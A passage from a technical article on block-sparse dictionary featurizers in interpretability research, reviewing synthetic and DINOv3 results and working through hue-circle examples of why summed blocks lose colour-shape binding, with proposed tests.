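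These results concern what blocks represent, but the evidence that models use them is weaker. Fel and colleagues set a "pretzel" block in the image generator SDXL to different points and got different pretzels, though they show this only with example images.

### Blocks that split and merge

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) obtained less favourable synthetic results in an independent re-analysis, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They trained the Grassmannian version on very similar data and obtained an average $R^2$ of 0.77. They used one fixed setting, whereas Fel and colleagues reported the best of many, which may explain some of the gap. They also compared the blocks with an ordinary autoencoder that had the same number of parameters, both before and after grouping its latents by two methods. They made the comparison on data with independent features and on data in which some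 features tended to occur together.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Autoencoder, first grouping method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder, second grouping method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping the autoencoder's latents afterwards considerably reduces the advantage of blocks over single latents. On the correlated data, however, grouping lost accuracy and blocks did not. These data matter more for binding, because attributes of real objects often occur together.

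Many of the features that a single block failed to capture were split across two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. The two blocks usually covered nearly orthogonal parts of the same manifold rather than different stretches of it. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs, so no feature was inherently too hard for a single block to capture. Jerpelea and Ananthram addressed the splitting with a rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for selection. On the correlated data, this rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

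Some blocks also merged unrelated features, so a block is not guaranteed to correspond to one property. Every block had three dimensions and could therefore hold up to three unrelated straight features. Mixing blocks of different sizes should have prevented this, but all four attempts to train such a dictionary failed, apparently because features settled in blocks of the wrong size early in training.

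In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) use labels to keep information about a concept together. They start from the vanilla version and use outlines of objects in photographs to initialise the blocks and guide training. The training loss rewards a block for responding on the patches an object covers and for reconstructing the difference between those patches and the background.

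Chang and Krutsylo trained dictionaries of 75 blocks on DINOv3 and showed AI reviewers the image regions where each block responded most strongly. The reviewers found a specific shared meaning in 93.4% of region pairs for the guided blocks, compared with 67.9% for blocks trained with the same losses but without the special initialisation and adaptive weighting, and 59.9% for blocks trained with no guidance. In larger dictionaries of 4,096 blocks, the share of the object-background difference that a single block reconstructed rose from 21.4% to 42.8%, but the variance explained fell from 80.4% to 76.9%.

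Some of the benefit extended to categories left out of the guidance. One guided block detected 66.1% of image crops containing an object from such a category, compared with 57.2% for an unguided block, at similar false-positive rates. But the guidance gathers information about object categories, and a block that responds consistently to dogs doesn't show which of two dogs is brown.

### Two objects in one block

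Suppose an image encoder pools a red square and a blue circle into one vector, and a dictionary has a colour block and a shape block. Place the hues on a circle of radius one, with red at 0 degrees and blue at 240 degrees. Red is then $(1, 0)$ and blue is $(-0.5, -0.87)$. In the shape block, let square be $(1,0)$ and circle be $(0,1)$. If the vector is a sum of these parts, the blocks contain

$$\text{colour: } (1,0) + (-0.5,-0.87) = (0.5,-0.87), \qquad \text{shape: } (1,0) + (0,1) = (1,1).$$

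A red circle and a blue square give the same two results, so the pairing is lost, as with a list of latents.

The colour block also loses which colours are present. Red and blue sum to $(0.5, -0.87)$, which lies on the hue circle at 300 degrees, so together they look like a single magenta object. The sum has a cosine similarity of 1 with magenta and only 0.5 with red and blue. The code therefore fails even the test of concept recognition set by Uselis and colleagues, because an absent colour scores highest. Flat latents for red and blue would have passed. The result is worse for red and cyan, which lie opposite each other and sum to zero, so the block would have zero norm and be inactive.

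If we know that exactly two objects contributed with equal strength, we can work out both hues from the direction and length of their sum, unless the hues are opposite. But we still can't tell which hue belongs to the square.

The additive mixture of manifolds excludes two colours in one block by definition, since each manifold contributes at most one point. The synthetic benchmark of Fel and colleagues also excludes this case, because it never draws the same manifold twice for one activation. The high scores on that benchmark are therefore not evidence about how a block handles two colours.

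### When a block can preserve the pairing

Language models store additive order indices in small subspaces, but in a pooled vector they add up to the same total whichever colour came first. To record the order, the index has to determine which coordinates store each colour. For example, a four-coordinate colour block could store the first object's hue in the first two coordinates and the second object's hue in the last two. The shape block could store shapes the same way.

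| Scene | Colour block | Shape block |
|---|---|---|
| Red square first, blue circle second | $(1, 0, -0.5, -0.87)$ | $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ |
| Red circle first, blue square second | $(1, 0, -0.5, -0.87)$ | $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ |

The codes now differ, and the shared places link each colour to a shape. This is matrix binding again. It uses one four-dimensional block instead of 100 role-specific latents, one for each of fifty hues in each of two places.

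The split features that Jerpelea and Ananthram observed could look like such a code. Two orthogonal colour blocks might hold either the colours of two objects or two halves of one object's colour. Swapping only the colour contributions between the blocks would distinguish these cases, because the model should exchange the objects' colours only if the blocks stand for different objects.

Strength could serve as the index instead, with one object's features twice as strong as the other's. This worked for a list of separate latents, but it fails on a plain hue circle. A strong red and a weak blue add up to

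$$2(1,0) + (-0.5,-0.87) = (1.5,-0.87),$$

while a strong magenta and a weak yellow add up to

$$2(0.5,-0.87) + (0.5,0.87) = (1.5,-0.87).$$

A manifold that curves through more dimensions can avoid this. Suppose the colour block also has a plane in which every hue appears at twice its angle, like the second component that Fel and colleagues found for curve orientation. In that plane, the first pair gives $(1.5, 0.87)$ and the second gives $(-1.5, -0.87)$. So a block can hold two values unambiguously if its manifold curves through enough dimensions, and matching strengths could then link each colour to its shape. Nobody has tested whether networks use curved manifolds this way.

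The other option is one block for the whole object. Putting the colour and shape coordinates side by side in a single block changes nothing, because adding two objects still adds the colours and the shapes separately. The coordinates must include products of colour and shape. If the block holds the outer product of each object's colour and shape vectors, the two scenes become

$$\text{red square, blue circle: } (1,\,-0.5,\,0,\,-0.87)$$

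$$\text{red circle, blue square: } (-0.5,\,1,\,-0.87,\,0).$$

Here a block could do better than composite latents on held-out combinations. Green lies at 120 degrees on the hue circle, so its vector is minus the sum of the red and blue vectors. The vector for a green square is therefore minus the sum of the vectors for a red square and a blue square. A dictionary that learned the block from red and blue objects could represent the green square exactly, while a dictionary of composites would have no latent for it.

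This only works if the network computes such products and the vectors for colours and shapes share few dimensions. Two dimensions for hue and two for shape multiply to give a block of four, but if fifty shapes have unrelated directions, the block needs 100 dimensions, far more than the two to four that Fel and colleagues typically observed. CLIP also looks like a poor candidate, because Uselis and colleagues could not predict its vectors for unseen objects from the objects' concepts. A small shared block of products should have made that possible.

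With a linear encoder, the coordinates of each of these blocks are weighted sums of the activation's entries, so a linear probe can find pairing information in them only if it could also find it in the activation. In the summary token of DINOv2, a linear probe found almost none. Products of a block's coordinates might still encode the pairing, but a dictionary that lists only the coordinates would not show it.

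### No direct test so far

None of the block-sparse studies tests entity–attribute binding. The closest on the vision side is a brief experiment by Jerpelea and Ananthram, who trained blocks on DINOv3 and CLIP and rendered images that varied in colour, shape, position, orientation and frequency. They found dedicated blocks for each property, which is encouraging evidence of reusable parts. But when a pooled vector adds two objects, separate blocks for colour and shape lose track of which colour belongs to which shape. They report no test with swapped colours.

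Fel and colleagues, and Chang and Krutsylo, trained on separate image patches. This makes binding easier because a patch usually shows one object, so its colour and shape blocks belong together by location. Linking patches, for example by recognising that two of them show the same object, requires a step beyond applying a block dictionary to each patch. Huang and colleagues mention earlier work that used quadratic probes to look for information about such links.

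In language models, the weekday experiments come closest to putting two values in one block. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and examined the activation at the final full stop. The activation stayed close to one day's direction and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. If the model had added both days in the weekday plane, the activation should have moved towards a point between them. When the days were two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle from the nearest day hardly changed.

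So this plane apparently records mainly one of the two days, rather than a mixture of both. The other may remain available at its own token. But the sentence describes only one flight on an uncertain day, so it doesn't test binding. A test of binding could use a sentence in which Alice's flight leaves on Monday and Bob's on Tuesday, then check whether editing the weekday block at some token changes Alice's day without changing Bob's.

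An easy first test of the dictionaries themselves would be to draw two points from the same manifold in Fel and colleagues' benchmark and link each to a point on a second manifold, using one of the codes above. If blocks recovered both points and their links, the same method would be worth trying on pooled image embeddings. Fel and colleagues suspect that language and video will need units other than blocks, and suggest that compositional structure may too.
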